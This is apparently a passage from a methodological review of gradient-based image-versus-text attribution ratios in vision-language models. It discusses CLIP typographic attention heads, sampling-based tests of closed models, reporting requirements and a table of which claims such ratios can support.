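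A third method, which projects internal vectors onto output words, gave clear maps for words such as "stairs" but diffuse ones for "move forward". None of these results measures the balance between image and text. The interventions show that the models respond to both, but blurring a picture and replacing a word with its opposite are not changes of equal size.

The study also shows how to handle models whose scores are on different scales. Some of the models predict one to three movements at a time and others three or four, which affects how far a path can diverge. When Oliveira Makowski and colleagues blur the models' memory of earlier images, they therefore normalise the scores for each model and look at how its sensitivity changes along the route, rather than comparing raw scores between the two groups.

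### A gradient ratio tested on attention heads

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to test a gradient ratio directly against causal effects. CLIP is a pair of encoders trained to match images with captions. Its image encoder can misclassify a photograph of a cat if the word "Goose" appears on it. Liu, Ye and colleagues wanted to find the attention heads that process such words.

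One of their baselines ranked heads directly by a gradient ratio. They compared this ranking with how much object recognition improved when they suppressed each head separately. The rank correlation was 0.654 for a small CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and 0.403 for a larger one, ViT-H/14. Squaring these correlations shows that the gradient ranking accounts for about 43% and 16% of the variation in the causal ranks. The gradient ranking is therefore good enough for choosing which heads to test first, but it can't replace the causal test.

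This result doesn't support image-to-text ratios in vision-language models. The "text" is words drawn in the picture, so both sides of the ratio are image patches. The ratio also ranks attention heads rather than tokens, and a rank correlation can't show whether the ratio's size is right.

Their control experiments also show that a score may not measure what its name suggests. In ViT-B/16, a related gradient score ranked heads almost the same way for scrambled letters as for real words (rank correlation 0.978), so it detects the shape of writing rather than its meaning. Plain borders without writing gave rankings that correlated at about 0.55 with the causal effects, so some of the heads may respond to borders in general.

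Liu, Ye and colleagues then applied their method to the vision encoders of three complete vision-language models. In InternVL3.5, switching off the selected heads changed the number of correct answers by at most 3 out of 3,166 in any test set. In Gemma 3, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off the selected ones on the easy and medium questions, but the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers on the hard questions. Without the random comparison, the improvement on the easier questions could have looked like evidence that the method had found the right heads.

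### Closed models

Users of closed models can't rescale internal vectors or take gradients at another point, but they can still change the photograph and the question. Villa and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o-mini both the original and the edited photographs.

*Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) estimates which parts of a picture affect GPT-Vision's answer by approximating a gradient map from the model's outputs alone. For open-ended questions, it measures how much the answer changes by the distance between text embeddings. In one example, the map assigned almost all importance to the left-hand one of two cars. In complex scenes, such as one with many sheep, it missed some of the objects. These maps rank regions within a picture, but they can't give a comparable score for the question, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel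 can.

If a service doesn't provide token probabilities, the analyst can ask each question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. With 100 answers for each of two photographs and a true rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 5-point difference would be weak evidence of a real effect. Differences in answer rates are also safer to use than differences in log-probabilities, because an answer that never appears has an estimated probability of zero and no finite logarithm.

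The analyst should put refusals and remarks such as "I can't see an image" in their own category. Swapping in another photograph causes fewer of these than leaving the image out. The provider may resize pictures, add hidden instructions or update the model, so the analyst should alternate the conditions instead of testing one photograph today and the other next week.

### What a report must state

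A reader can judge an attribution ratio only if its report includes:

- the claim in terms of sensitivity, removal or being right because of the image;
- the model version, the full prompt format and the output that the score explains;
- the point in the model where the analyst took the gradient, and the exact formula;
- how the analyst combined vector entries and tokens, including whether the scores kept their signs;
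- the number of image, question, template and earlier answer tokens;
- the distribution of vector lengths for each kind of token, not just the mean;
- for integrated gradients, the baselines, the number of steps and the difference between the signed total and the change in output;
- for replacement tests, what replaced each input, the three drops and how often the top answer changed;
- the number of prompts, the uncertainty and the results of the four checks.

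Token counts are especially important to check because they vary so much between datasets. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, image tokens make up about 78% of a sequence for chest X-rays and 93% for VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people. If every token had the same score, the image-to-text ratio of sums would be about 3.5 for the X-rays and 13 for VizWiz.

Some uses of gradients don't need this correction. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* uses gradients to find influential training examples, and giving image and text equal weight in the gradient had little effect. Image and text activate many of the same directions in that model's internal space, so changing their relative weight hardly changes the combined direction. But a share of attribution depends directly on the size of the image and text totals.

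### Keep, repair or drop

Whether to keep a ratio depends on the claim it is meant to support as well as on its score. A gradient that is good enough for choosing which patches to test may be useless for deciding whether a model relies more on images or text.

Comparisons between versions of one model are a borderline case. If fine-tuning raises the ratio of image to text gradient norms by 50% while the median length of the image token vectors falls by a third, the shorter vectors alone could explain the entire rise. If the lengths of both image and text vectors barely change and a repaired score shows the same rise, the ratio is reasonable evidence that sensitivity changed. Showing that reliance changed still requires a replacement test on both versions.

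The image shares of 27.68% for LLaVA-1.5 and 24.89% for InstructBLIP don't show which of the two relies more on images, because models differ in the scale of their image tokens, the number of image tokens and their prompt templates. Krojer and colleagues found that the entries of the longest image tokens were about 100 times larger with some language models than with others. Leaving out gradients doesn't solve the problem either, because *Tracing the Evidence* found biased rankings when other attribution methods for text were applied directly to images and text together.

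| Claim or use | Decision | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Some image patches matter more than others, or some words more than others | Keep | Correct for differences in length within the modality, and remove high- and low-scoring tokens as a test |
| These tokens, layers or heads are worth testing first | Keep | Run causal tests on them, on some with low scores and on a random selection |
| Fine-tuning made a model more sensitive to images | Repair | Use the same prompts, confirm that vector lengths are stable, apply a length correction and run replacement tests on both versions |
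| A model relies more on text than on images | Drop | Report the three replacement drops and the number of changed answers |
| One model relies more on images than another | Drop | Give both models the same replacement photographs and questions |
| An answer is right because of the image | Drop | Swap in a photograph for which a different answer is right |
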